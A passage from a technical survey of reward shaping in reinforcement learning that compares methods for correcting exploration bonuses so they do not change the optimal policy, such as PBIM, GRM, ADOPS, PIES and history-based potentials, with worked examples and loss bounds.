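The same debt can be repaid earlier. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), from the second 2024 paper by Forbes and colleagues, lets the designer choose a repayment schedule. Let m(t, i) be the fraction of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The corrected bonus is

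F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i)Fᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over all steps i up to and including t. The schedule has to meet two conditions. "Fully matching" means that the fractions for each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode. "Future-agnostic" means that the agent never repays a bonus before receiving it.

The table compares three valid schedules for a three-step episode with bonuses of 0.81, 0.45 and 0.3, and γ = 0.9. The last schedule cancels half of the first bonus at step 2 and everything else at step 3.

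| Step | Uncorrected bonus | All at the end (PBIM) | One step later | Half early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −1.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Discounted total | 1.458 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the "one step later" column, for example, the value is 0.45 − 0.81/0.9 = −0.45 at step 2 and −0.45/0.9 = −0.5 at step 3. The third bonus cancels in the same step the agent receives it, because there is no later step.

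The entries for steps 2 and 3 also show why the proof works. Discounted back to step 2, they add up to −0.9 in all three schedules (0.45 − 1.35, −0.45 − 0.45 and 0 − 0.9), which is the debt from step 1. The remaining total would still have been −0.9 if the agent had passed up the bonus of 0.45 at step 2, so the bonus gives it no lasting reason to choose one action over another.

Suppose the schedule never subtracts the bonus from step 2. It is then no longer fully matching, and the total rises by 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, which the agent gets only by visiting the novel state. If the schedule instead subtracts the third bonus before the agent receives it, the episode still totals 0, but at step 3 the subtraction has already happened and the agent can still receive the bonus of 0.3. This gives the agent a reason to seek the bonus, so GRM also needs the future-agnostic condition.

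The formula is sensitive to small mistakes. The definition of PBIM printed in a 2025 paper by Forbes and colleagues divides each deduction by γ one time too many. In the example, this would make the final deduction about 1.67 instead of 1.5 and the total −0.135, so the agent would lose return for exploring.

Forbes and colleagues mostly use a fixed delay, cancelling each bonus D steps later or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. A delay of 0 removes the bonus, and a delay longer than the episode gives PBIM. With a delay of 1, only the latest bonus remains to be cancelled, so the method is ordinary potential-based shaping with Φₜ = F_{t−1}/γ, the novelty of the state the agent has just reached. They also prove that every potential-based shaping reward fits the GRM formula for some bonus and schedule. In small grid environments, they report that some schedules did better than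 both PBIM and the uncorrected bonus.

### Correcting the bonus from the learner's own estimates

Under both PBIM and GRM, no action can change the bonus still to come, even when the bonus and the task favour the same action. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS; Forbes et al., 2025) changes a bonus only where it conflicts with the task. It needs two critics, one for the task reward and one for the bonus.

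Let V_E(s) be the expected task return from state s under the current policy, and Q_E(s, a) the same after taking action a first. Let V_I be the expected return from the bonus, including corrections. Define

Ω = [V_E(s) + V_I(s)] − [Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s′)].

The first bracket is the total that the agent expects from s, and the second is the total it expects if it takes a. ADOPS adds this to the bonus F:

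- If Q_E(s, a) < V_E(s), the action is worse for the task than the current policy, and the method adds the smaller of 0 and Ω − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the action's total to just below the policy's total if it was higher.
- If Q_E(s, a) ≥ V_E(s), the method adds the larger of 0 and Ω, which raises the action's total to the policy's total if it was lower.

In the A–B environment with a bonus of 0.5, under a policy that always finishes, going back is worth 0.81 on the task and 0.45 from the next bonus, or 1.26 in total, while finishing is worth 1. Because going back is worth less than finishing on the task alone, ADOPS subtracts 0.26 + ε, which lowers the total for going back to just below 1 and makes finishing the better choice.

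Starting from B, a policy that always goes back collects a total of about 2.37, all from the bonus, while finishing is worth 1. ADOPS adds 1.37 to finishing, so the two actions tie, and a learner that is already looping has no clear reason to stop. The proof excludes this outcome by assuming that the learning algorithm converges only to "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing its action in one state gives a policy that is at least as good when judged from the old policy and strictly better when judged from the new one. Looping is unstable by this definition. Forbes and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for any competent learner that explores small changes to its policy, but the reward formula alone does not guarantee it.

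The theorem also requires exact values for the current policy. If the task critic overestimates the value of going back by 0.2, just over the action gap of 0.19, its estimate rises from 0.81 to 1.01. ADOPS then treats going back as at least as good as finishing and does not correct the harmful bonus. Forbes and colleagues argue that if the critic's errors stay bounded and its estimates converge, learning with ADOPS inherits the convergence properties of learning without it. This result is weaker than invariance with an arbitrary critic.

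In return, ADOPS allows episodes that never end and bonuses that depend on future actions, which PBIM and GRM do not. It can also keep auxiliary rewards that don't change the optimal policy but can't be derived from a potential, such as F = R, which doubles the task reward. The ideal version of ADOPS, which uses the optimal values, leaves this bonus unchanged, while GRM would cancel it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

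Forbes and colleagues trained agents with PPO and RND on Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent depends heavily on exploration because it has to complete long sequences of moves before it scores anything. Episodes could last 4,500 steps and the discount for the bonus was 0.99, so PBIM could multiply an early bonus by more than 10¹⁹ before subtracting it from the final reward. The agents with PBIM almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored. They ran each version of PBIM only once, but they observed final rewards of this size directly, so the huge subtractions are a convincing explanation for the failure.

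GRM worked better with shorter delays, and best with a delay of one step. Even so, over ten runs per version it scored significantly lower than uncorrected RND (p = 0.009 with normalisation and 0.031 without).

The three ADOPS variants, with 20 runs each, all scored significantly higher than GRM and higher on average than uncorrected RND. Only ADOPES was significantly better than RND (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, because it is the best of three comparisons with the same baseline.

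ADOPES multiplies the correction by a factor that grows from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent starts with the full RND bonus. Forbes and colleagues chose this because the critics are less accurate early in training. Phasing in the correction may also help exploration. For a policy that never reaches a task reward, Q_E and V_E are both 0, so ADOPS would raise every action with a below-average bonus to the average and weaken the signal that guides exploration. But the theorem requires the full correction, which ADOPES reaches only at the end of training, so the agent with the best score trained almost entirely outside the theorem's conditions.

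### Potentials over the whole training history

The fourth correction comes from Lidayan and colleagues, who start from the question of how much an agent ought to explore. Their model is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent does not know which decision process it is in, but has a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate. In the new process:

- A state consists of the agent's current state and its entire history of states, actions and rewards.
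- The actions and the discount are those of the original task.
- The expected rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities given the history.

A policy in this process chooses each action based on everything the agent has experienced so far, so the policy is a learning algorithm. The optimal policy is the algorithm with the highest expected return over the agent's lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

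Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. With probability 0.1, a nearby bush has food and gives 150 per step; otherwise it gives nothing. Moving between the plants gives a reward of −5. At γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420, while visiting the bush once, and returning if it has no food, is worth about 600. A learner that ignores the option of returning compares staying on the weed with moving to the bush for good, which is worth 280, so it never visits the bush. An exploration bonus can compensate for this mistake.

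The value of information is how much knowing the history raises the best expected return from the current state. It is high for checking the bush and zero for watching a noisy screen. A prediction-error bonus misleads the agent because it rewards surprise, whether or not the surprising observation is useful.

Since the history is part of the state, a designer can define a potential φ(h) over histories, such as the number of distinct states the agent has visited across all of training. The shaping reward is γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h′ is the history after one more step. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this form is necessary and sufficient to ensure that every learning algorithm optimal for the shaped rewards is also optimal for the original ones, whatever the prior. The sufficiency proof uses the same telescoping sum as before, with the usual conditions on the final potential.

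This theorem applies to meta-learning, in which an outer learner trains an inner learning algorithm on many tasks. The outer learner receives the shaping reward, but the inner algorithm observes only the task rewards, so its history does not include the shaping reward.

Each task in the experiment was a bandit, a choice between two slot-machine arms. One arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and the inner learner had ten pulls to find and use the better one. Without shaping, the outer learner produced algorithms that at first tried both arms too often. Lidayan and colleagues therefore set the potential to the number of pulls of the first arm that had paid. Over ten training runs, the shaped outer learner found good algorithms sooner and still reached the optimal strategy.

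Adding the same count to the reward as a plain bonus produced an algorithm that never became optimal. If the poor arm is the first to give a reward, which has about a one in ten chance when the agent picks arms at random, the bonus makes it best to keep pulling that arm regardless of its later rewards.

### Rising potentials in ordinary reinforcement learning

The theorem above is not enough for most designers, who want a good policy for one task rather than a good learning algorithm. Suppose the potential φ is the agent's current prediction error, which rises while the agent watches a noisy screen and falls when it looks away. Over a single episode of N steps, shaping leaves a term γᴺφ in the return, with φ evaluated at the final step, so the agent gains by finishing each episode in front of the screen.

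Lidayan and colleagues also require that the potential be bounded and never decrease during training. In the introduction they write that such potentials "preserve the optimal MDP policy at convergence". In the theorem they state more cautiously that the potentials "eventually preserve approximate optimality". This means that for every ε > 0 there is a training step H after which any policy the learner produces that maximises the shaped return has a task return within ε of the best.

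The proof uses the fact that a bounded sequence that never decreases converges. After some step H, the potential therefore rises by less than ε in total during the learner's actual training, so it can account for less than ε of the advantage of a policy that maximises the shaped return. If a task has finitely many deterministic policies, choosing ε smaller than the gap between the best and second-best returns leaves only optimal policies, so the two wordings agree for such tasks.

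The theorem gives no estimate of H. A count of visited states may stay level for a million steps and then jump when the agent finds a new room, so a level count does not prove that H has passed.

Episodes must all have the same length, because otherwise a positive potential left at the end would give the agent a reason to end episodes early, as would any shared terminal potential above 0 in a discounted task. Lidayan and colleagues correct this by multiplying the final potential by γ once more for each step by which the episode falls short of the maximum length, so that its discounted value is the same for every episode length.

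Lidayan and colleagues tested a rising potential, the number of different levers tried so far, on a task with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 on every pull. A DQN agent with this shaping tried more levers than one that explored only through random actions, and it still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. When they instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and others. Variety in recent pulls falls when the agent repeats levers, so the agent could earn that reward indefinitely.

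The other test was Mountain Car, where a car must first drive up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. The task reward is −1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three uses of the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each:

- As a plain bonus, the distance helped the car climb higher early on. The agent then learned to avoid the goal, since reaching it would have ended the supply of bonuses.
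- As an ordinary state potential, the distance did not prevent the agent from learning the task but did not help either, perhaps because rolling back down costs the agent what it earned on the way up.
- With the greatest distance so far as a history potential, smoothed over time, the agent explored further and reached the goal sooner. Rolling back does not reduce this potential.

Prediction errors go up and down, so a designer cannot use them directly as a rising potential. For the eight-state TV problem, Lidayan and colleagues split the bonus into a state potential, which measured the error of a fixed model, and a history potential, which measured the learned model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. Over 20 runs, the agent reached the task reward sooner with the converted bonus than with no bonus, and it did not become fixated on the TV. However, they set the fixed model's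 errors by hand, to 3 in the four states nearest the reward and at most 1 elsewhere. The state potential therefore guided the agent towards the reward from the start, which makes the experiment a weak test of exploration, though still a good test of safety.

### Choosing a correction

A bonus that cannot change the optimum is useful only because it can change what the agent tries first. PBIM relies on the agent learning about the bonus sooner than about the later subtraction that cancels it. In the easiest DoorKey setting, normalised PBIM was slower than the uncorrected bonus, and Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to ignore the bonus before solving the task. A shorter GRM delay keeps the subtracted amounts small, but the agent then learns to ignore the bonus sooner.

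Lidayan and colleagues have a different objection to cancelling the whole bonus by the end of each episode. They argue that what an agent learns in one episode keeps its value after the episode ends. Their rising potentials carry over between episodes and reward each discovery only once. However, a designer has to find a suitable measure of progress for each task, whereas PBIM, GRM and ADOPS can use an existing bonus.

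| Correction | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What happens to the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Episodes end, the bonus does not depend on later actions, and the learner can track what it owes | The same optimal policies throughout training | The agent keeps it until the last step, when the charge can be enormous |
| GRM | As for PBIM, with full repayment and none in advance | The same optimal policies throughout training | The agent keeps it for the chosen delay |
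| ADOPS | Accurate estimates for the current policy, and a learner that converges only to stable policies | An optimal policy at convergence | It survives where it agrees with the task |
| Rising history potential | A bounded potential that never decreases, and episodes of equal length or an adjusted final potential | Policies that maximise the shaped return eventually come within any chosen margin of the optimum | It rewards new progress and stops guiding the agent when progress stops |

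For short episodes with a discount close to 1, normalised PBIM is the simplest choice for an existing bonus. At γ = 0.99, delaying a deduction by 100 steps multiplies it by 2.7, and delaying it by 1,000 steps multiplies it by about 23,000, so a designer can check beforehand whether the final penalty will outweigh the task reward. For long episodes, ADOPS has the best direct evidence of the three automatic methods, but from only one game. Lidayan and colleagues tested their potentials only on small problems, so it is not known how those potentials would compare in Montezuma's Revenge.

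## Letting the auxiliary reward fade out

A designer can also keep a plain bonus F and reduce its weight β during training. The agent learns from R + βF, where β starts at 1 and falls towards 0. F can have any form, because in the end the agent learns from the task reward R alone.

The aim is to recover the task's optimal policy in the limit, so unlike with exact invariance, the best policy for the agent's current reward may still be wrong for the task when training stops. In the A–B environment, under the earlier schedule that cuts a bonus of 0.5 by 10% every thousand steps, that policy stays wrong until the ninth cut. A theorem about the limit does not give the number of cuts needed, so the designer has to work it out from the environment.

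### How small the bonus has to be

Suppose F always lies between 0 and M. Over a whole run, the weighted bonuses then add at least 0 and at most

βM + γβM + γ²βM + … = βM/(1 − γ)

to the return. The optimal Q-value of every action therefore rises by an amount in this range. In the worst case, the best action gains nothing and a rival gains the full amount. The best action still wins if

βM/(1 − γ) < action gap.

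The condition has to hold for the smallest gap in any state to cover the whole task. Where several actions tie for best, the bonus may favour one of them, which is still optimal for the task. If F can also be negative, down to −M, the left-hand side doubles.

In the A–B environment with M = 0.5, the condition is 5β < 0.19, so any β below 0.038 is safe. The exact threshold is much higher, at about β = 0.42, because finishing stays optimal as long as the bonus is below about 0.211.

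The bound is so cautious because it combines a loss and a gain that no single plan has. It assumes that the agent loses only 0.19 of its task return, as it does by taking one extra lap, but collects a bonus at every step. One extra lap earns only one bonus, and even looping forever, which loses the entire task return of 1, earns a bonus only every second step.

| Discount | Action gap in B | Safe β from the bound | Exact threshold for β |
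|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.038 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 0.0098 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.040 |

The bound is exact in some environments. Suppose the agent chooses once between two rooms that it can never leave, and the better room is worth 0.19 more on the task. If every step into or inside the worse room earns the full bonus and the better room earns none, the worse room becomes the optimal choice exactly when βM/(1 − γ) exceeds 0.19. A designer who knows only the gap, the discount and M therefore cannot get a better bound.

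In long tasks the gap becomes tiny. At γ = 0.99, wasting two steps when a reward of 1 is 100 steps away lowers the discounted return by about 0.007, and with M = 0.5 the bound allows a β of only about 0.00015. A designer also rarely knows the gap before solving the task. The bound is more useful as a proof that, with finitely many states and actions, some positive weight is harmless. A fading bonus therefore stops changing the optimum after a finite number of cuts, before it reaches 0. On the schedule above, the bound guarantees this after 32 cuts, although 9 are enough.

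The same bound applies to a mistake designers can make when fading a potential-based reward. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying the whole reward by a changing weight wₖ loses exact invariance. The weight has to go inside the potential, which gives γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s). Multiplying the whole reward instead adds an extra γ(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)Φ(s′) for entering s′. If Φ(B) = 0.5 and the weight falls by 0.001 per step, this extra reward is at most 0.00045 and adds at most 0.0045 to any return. The mistake does no harm here because 0.0045 is far below the gap of 0.19.

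### Old bonuses in the learner's estimates

Once the bonus is small enough, the optimal policy is the intended one, but the agent's value estimates still include earlier bonuses. Suppose a Q-learning agent has trained with the full bonus of 0.5 until it accurately values moving from A to B at about 2.63, going back at about 2.37 and finishing at 1. The designer then removes the bonus completely. If each update corrects half of the error, the greedy agent goes back to A fourteen more times before its estimate for going back drops below 1.

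The delay can also last forever. If the agent has never tried finishing and its estimate for that action is still 0, the estimate for going back shrinks towards 0 but never falls below it, so the agent keeps looping for no reward.

### Policy-invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues avoid stale bonuses by keeping the advice out of the reward. Their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), maintains two tables. The first holds Q-values that the agent learns from the task reward alone, using Sarsa. The second, written here as G, holds the expected return from the instructor's reward alone. (The original stores the negative of G and subtracts it, which comes to the same thing.) When the agent acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest

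Q(s, a) + ξG(s, a).

The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, so a larger C makes the fade slower.

The original PIES method leaves the reward unchanged and fades only the auxiliary reward's influence on action choice. But Forbes and colleagues describe PIES as shrinking the shaping rewards themselves, and in their own experiment they fade the coefficient of an exploration bonus. Consistent with the original method, Bahrpeyma lists PIES among the methods that leave the reward unchanged, outside the scope of theorems about R + F.

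At a fixed weight, the difference doesn't change which actions the agent prefers. Sarsa evaluates the policy the agent is following, and returns from two rewards add up, so with accurate tables Q + ξG equals the Q-value of that policy under R + ξF. With an advice reward of 0.5 for entering B, a PIES agent therefore loops as long as ξ is above 0.42, just like an agent with a faded bonus.

The two agents behave differently when the weight falls. A PIES agent that has been looping has a value for going back of 0 in its task table and 2.37 in its advice table. If its estimate for finishing is accurate, at 1, it finishes on the first visit to B after ξ drops below 0.42. The advice never entered its task estimates, so it does not need fourteen laps to unlearn it.

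Behboudian and colleagues argue for invariance in a few lines rather than in a numbered theorem. Once ξ is 0, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner that starts from the estimates it has collected so far. Sarsa converges to the optimal policy under certain conditions, whatever its starting estimates, so PIES does too. Because the guarantee comes entirely from Sarsa, it covers any advice, however bad, and would hold equally well if the designer dropped the advice after one episode. It doesn't bound how long the agent needs to converge after the advice has gone.

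The experiments tested recovery from bad advice only in the 2 × 2 grid that had exposed the flaw in the 2015 method, and the PIES agent found the shortest route there. With good advice in the same grid, it learned faster than plain Sarsa, but only slightly because the task is so easy. Good advice produced clearer gains in a 20 × 20 grid and on cart-pole.

Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each kind of advice. In the small grid they tried 5, 10, 20 and 50, and found that 5 worked best for bad advice and 50 for good advice. The agent therefore recovered from bad advice under a schedule that discarded the advice after five episodes. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way.

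Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the schedule with a choice at the start of every episode between following the task estimates and following the advice. Their simplest version picks each with equal probability until the average return from following the advice falls below the average from following the task estimates, then drops the advice permanently.

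Comparing past returns can mislead the agent when the advice is helpful but suboptimal. In one test, a distant goal gave a reward of 100 and the advice led to a nearer one that gave 5. An agent that usually picked whichever option had produced higher returns so far kept following the advice, because its own estimates needed many episodes to produce comparable returns. Two other versions extrapolate how much each option could still improve, and both eventually found the larger reward. Their confidence bounds assume that neither option's expected return ever falls and that practice with one doesn't affect the other. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the method's purpose, which is to improve the task estimates using experience collected while following the advice. Satsangi and Behboudian also tested neural network learners on cart-pole and Pong, but only with advice from trained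 agents, so those runs don't test recovery from bad advice.

### Reward priors that give way to data

Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, make the rate at which the guidance fades depend on the data. The designer specifies in advance a probability distribution over the expected reward for each action in each state. The agent updates this distribution with the rewards it observes and uses the updated mean as the shaping reward, according to Okudo and Yamada's summary.

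In a simple version of this idea, the designer gives the prior the weight of k observations. If the prior mean is m and the agent has seen n rewards with an average of r̄, the estimated reward is

(km + nr̄)/(k + n).

Suppose the designer believes that moving from A to B gives 0.5, when it really gives nothing. With k = 10, the estimate falls below the threshold of 0.211 after 14 moves, but with k = 1,000 it takes 1,369 moves. A confident wrong prior can therefore keep the estimate above the threshold until training ends. Bahrpeyma also warns that the prior is a modelling choice, and that updating does not ensure that a wrong one becomes unimportant soon enough.

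The prior belief about an action fades only when the agent takes that action. If the prior wrongly assigns a reward of −1 to finishing, a greedy agent never finishes, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the prior. A bonus that decays on a fixed schedule would disappear even if the agent never finished.

Marom and Rosman prove that, under suitable conditions, a Q-learning agent using their method still learns the task's optimal policy. In a gridworld and in backgammon, agents with intuitive priors learned significantly faster. These results are evidence that good priors help, but they don't show how long a bad one would persist.

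### Count-based bonuses with finite-time guarantees

An exploration bonus that depends on visit counts also fades as data come in. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a family of algorithms that includes one with such a bonus, MBIE-EB. The agent builds a model of the environment from its experience. When it plans with this model, it adds

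β/√n(s, a)

to the estimated reward of each action, where n(s, a) is how often it has taken action a in state s.

The square root matches the way random errors shrink, because an average over n outcomes is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so a β proportional to 1/(1 − γ) can cover the likely error in every estimate. The agent's estimates are then almost certainly too high rather than too low. When the agent follows the plan that looks best, either the plan is nearly as good as it looks, or the agent soon takes an action with a large remaining bonus, which shrinks that bonus. The second case can occur only a limited number of times.

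This reasoning leads to a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. As *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) explains, such a guarantee limits, with high probability, the number of time steps at which the algorithm is not near-optimal. Unlike a limit theorem, it gives a numerical bound. However, some of these steps can come late in training, when the agent reaches a state it has rarely visited. The usual definition also compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent that has fallen into a pit with no exit counts as near-optimal.

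The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate count for each state-action pair, a known range for the rewards, and an agent that replans as its model changes. Replanning prevents stale estimates because every new plan uses the current bonuses. A neural network agent that receives 1/√n as an ordinary reward learns from it gradually, so its estimates can lag behind the current bonuses.

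The required bonuses are also large. At γ = 0.9, a bonus must be about 16/√n to cover the error in a single estimate with 99 per cent confidence. The action-gap bound certifies the plan in the A–B environment only when the bonus falls below 0.019, which requires about 734,000 tries of every action. Solving the two-state problem exactly, with equal counts for all three actions, reduces this to about 21,000. Some later algorithms scale the bonus with the variance of the observed outcomes instead of using one constant everywhere, which helps in predictable environments like this one. Rao and Whiteson, who propose a competing algorithm, say that interval estimation has weaker bounds than some alternatives and needs careful tuning.

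Other results bound the regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. If the regret after T steps grows like √T, the average regret per step shrinks like 1/√T. Regret includes the reward lost while exploring, so an agent that explores for most of the T steps and acts well only at the end will have high regret.

*Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs*, by Qian, Fruit and colleagues, studies bonuses for tasks that have no discount and never end. Its algorithm for discrete problems, SCAL+, assumes that the environment is weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The designer must also supply an upper bound on the span, which measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward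 in the long run. The bonus needs this bound to set its scale because, without a discount, 1/(1 − γ) no longer limits the size of returns. If the bound supplied is lower than the true span, the algorithm's guarantee no longer applies.

### What the learner has to supply

For PIES and reward priors, the result in the limit depends on the learner itself converging. The standard theorems for tabular Q-learning require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The looping agent with an untried exit shows why. Removing the bonus corrects the decision problem, but the agent never discovers this because it never tries the exit. Sarsa also needs its random exploration to fade, because it evaluates the policy it follows, including the random actions. The exploration has to fade slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, so a rate that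 reaches 0 after a fixed number of episodes does not satisfy the theorem.

The step size, the fraction of each error that the learner corrects, must shrink at the right speed. For each state and action, the step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the learner can correct any early mistake, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions.

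A learner that estimates the reward by averaging all of its experience is slow to forget a bonus. Suppose the first 1,000 moves from A to B earned 0.5 each and later moves earn nothing. The learner's estimate after n moves in total is 500/n, so it needs another 1,369 moves to get below 0.211. A wrong prior worth 1,000 observations causes the same delay. With a constant step size, the learner forgets much faster, but its estimates keep fluctuating if the rewards are noisy.

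The auxiliary reward must also fade slowly enough to help. If an agent needs 200 episodes to reach the goal for the first time, an auxiliary reward that disappears after 50 may leave it with no reward to learn from. The limit theorem still holds in that case, because it doesn't bound how long learning takes.

### Neural networks that do not recover

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, can get stuck even when they never rule out an action completely. Suppose the agent finishes from B with probability p, which a softmax computes from a single adjustable number. The slope of the expected return with respect to that number is

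p(1 − p) × [Q(B, finish) − Q(B, go back)].

If a bonus has pushed p down to 0.001, the slope is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5 for the same difference in Q-values. After the bonus is removed, the agent still improves, but it may barely change within the training budget.

Forbes and colleagues tested a faded bonus with neural networks on Montezuma's Revenge. They adapted PIES to reduce the coefficient of the RND bonus linearly, from 1 at the start to 0 at the halfway point of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the bonus approached 0 and never recovered in the second half. Over 20 runs for each method, they finished with lower scores than agents that kept the full bonus, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). All three ADOPS variants, which corrected the bonus instead of removing it, scored significantly higher than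 the faded version.

The change in the decision problem cannot by itself explain the drop. Removing a bonus does not lower any policy's task return, so the policies that scored well before halfway would have scored just as well afterwards. The agents' policies must therefore have changed. Perhaps the agents needed the bonus to keep reaching the rare task rewards, without which the training signal was too weak to maintain what they had learned. A nearly fixed policy, as in the formula above, could explain why they did not recover, but not the initial drop. Forbes and colleagues did not separate these causes.

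They conclude that PIES struggles to preserve the optimum and use the bonus effectively at the same time. The experiment supports this only for one game and one schedule, and it tested a faded exploration bonus rather than the two separate tables of the original method. The good early scores may have come simply from a lower bonus coefficient, which seems to suit this game, since one of the ADOPS variants learned faster when its bonus started at half the usual size. Stopping the fade at a small positive weight might have kept the agents exploring. By the action-gap argument, this can leave the optimal policy unchanged if the weight is small enough, but nobody knows the action gap in Montezuma's Revenge.

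## Bounding the task return that can be lost

A designer may keep a plain bonus at full weight throughout training, even though it could change the optimal policy. The designer can still prove a limit on how much task return the agent can lose.

### A bound from the range of the auxiliary reward

Suppose F always lies between Fmin and Fmax. Let π\* be optimal for the task reward R and π′ optimal for R + F, and write J_R and J_F for a policy's expected return from each reward. Since π′ has the highest total,

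J_R(π′) + J_F(π′) ≥ J_R(π\*) + J_F(π\*),

which rearranges to

J_R(π\*) − J_R(π′) ≤ J_F(π′) − J_F(π\*).

The left side is the task return that the agent loses, and the right side is the auxiliary return that it gains in exchange. The return from F is at least Fmin/(1 − γ) and at most Fmax/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most

(Fmax − Fmin)/(1 − γ).

A designer can use the action-gap threshold for a fading bonus to determine when the optimum stays the same, but this bound also applies when the optimum changes. If the trained policy falls short of the best total return by ε, the bound grows by ε.

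In the A–B environment with a bonus of 0.5 for entering B, the bound is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The agent loops and, starting from A, loses the entire task return of 0.9, so a bound of 5 is not useful here. The bound falls below 0.9 only for bonuses under 0.09, which are too small to change the optimal policy in this environment.

In episodic tasks, the range of F has to include 0 because the agent receives nothing after the episode ends. Adding 0.5 to every step makes looping optimal, but the range would be zero if 0 were left out. Including 0 makes the range 0.5, so the bound is again 5.

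In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the bound that replaces the range of F with twice its largest absolute value. This gives 10 for the bonus of 0.5. Subtracting 0.25 from F at every step, including the steps after the episode ends, reduces the largest absolute value to 0.25 and brings the bound back to 5.

The bound loosens as γ approaches 1 because it covers the worst case, in which the agent collects Fmax at every step and the task's optimal policy collects Fmin at every step. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted number of steps, which is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The bound for the bonus of 0.5 therefore rises from 5 to 50 and 500, while the true loss from A rises only from 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.999.

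The bound is more useful in tasks that give rewards at every step, because task returns there also grow with 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying a return by 1 − γ gives a weighted average reward per step, and the loss in that average is at most Fmax − Fmin at any discount. If the best policy averages 1 per step and F has a range of 0.01, the agent loses at most 1% of that average. However, designers mostly want auxiliary rewards for tasks that rarely give rewards, where the bound is less useful.

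### Shortening the horizon with a heuristic

Training with a smaller discount reduces the number of steps that count, but it also makes the agent neglect distant rewards. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, compensate with a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best achievable return from each state. Their method, HuRL, trains the agent on the reward

R + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

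with the discount λγ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything later.

If h equals the optimal value function V\*, the agent finds the optimal policy at any λ. In the A–B environment with λ = 0.5, going back from B is then worth 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.81 and finishing is worth 1, the same values as in the original task.

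HuRL has the same optimal policies as potential-based shaping that uses h as the potential and the original γ in the shaping term, but trains the agent with the discount λγ. The usual invariance theorem does not apply to either version, because the training discount differs from the task's discount.

Cheng and colleagues split the task return that a policy loses into two parts, regret and bias. Let Ṽ\* and Q̃\* be the optimal values in the reshaped problem. The regret is

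Σ γᵗ E[Ṽ\*(sₜ) − Q̃\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the states and actions come from running the policy in the original environment. It measures how far each action falls short of the best one in the reshaped problem, so it is zero if the learner solves that problem perfectly. The learner has to act well in every state it visits, not only at the start. The bias is the loss that remains:

V\*(s₀) − Ṽ\*(s₀) + (1 − λ)γ Σ γᵗ E[h(sₜ₊₁) − Ṽ\*(sₜ₊₁)].

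The sum measures how much h overstates the reshaped values along the agent's route. If h(A) is 2 instead of 0.9 and λ is 0.5, going back once is worth 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 1.31, so the agent loops. From A, the first part of the bias is 0.9 − 1.07 = −0.17 and the second is 1.07, and they add up to the true loss of 0.9.

A smaller λ makes the reshaped problem easier to solve, which tends to reduce the regret, but it gives errors in h more influence. If h is within ε of V\* everywhere, after adding whatever constant makes the fit best, Cheng and colleagues bound the bias by

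(1 − λγ)²ε/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, this bound is about 30ε. Another inequality in their paper leads to a sharper bound, 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ), which is 9ε at the same values and vanishes at λ = 1, as it should. Both bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1 with λ fixed.

An "improvable" heuristic avoids this growth. It satisfies

max E[R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

in every state, where the maximum is over actions. Such a heuristic never exceeds Ṽ\*, so the sum in the bias is at most zero. What remains is at most the largest amount by which h underestimates V\* along the optimal policy's route, whatever the discount. The faulty h(A) = 2 fails the test, because the best action in A gives only 0.9 × 1. The true values of any policy pass it, however poor the policy, though a poor policy's values may underestimate V\* by a lot.

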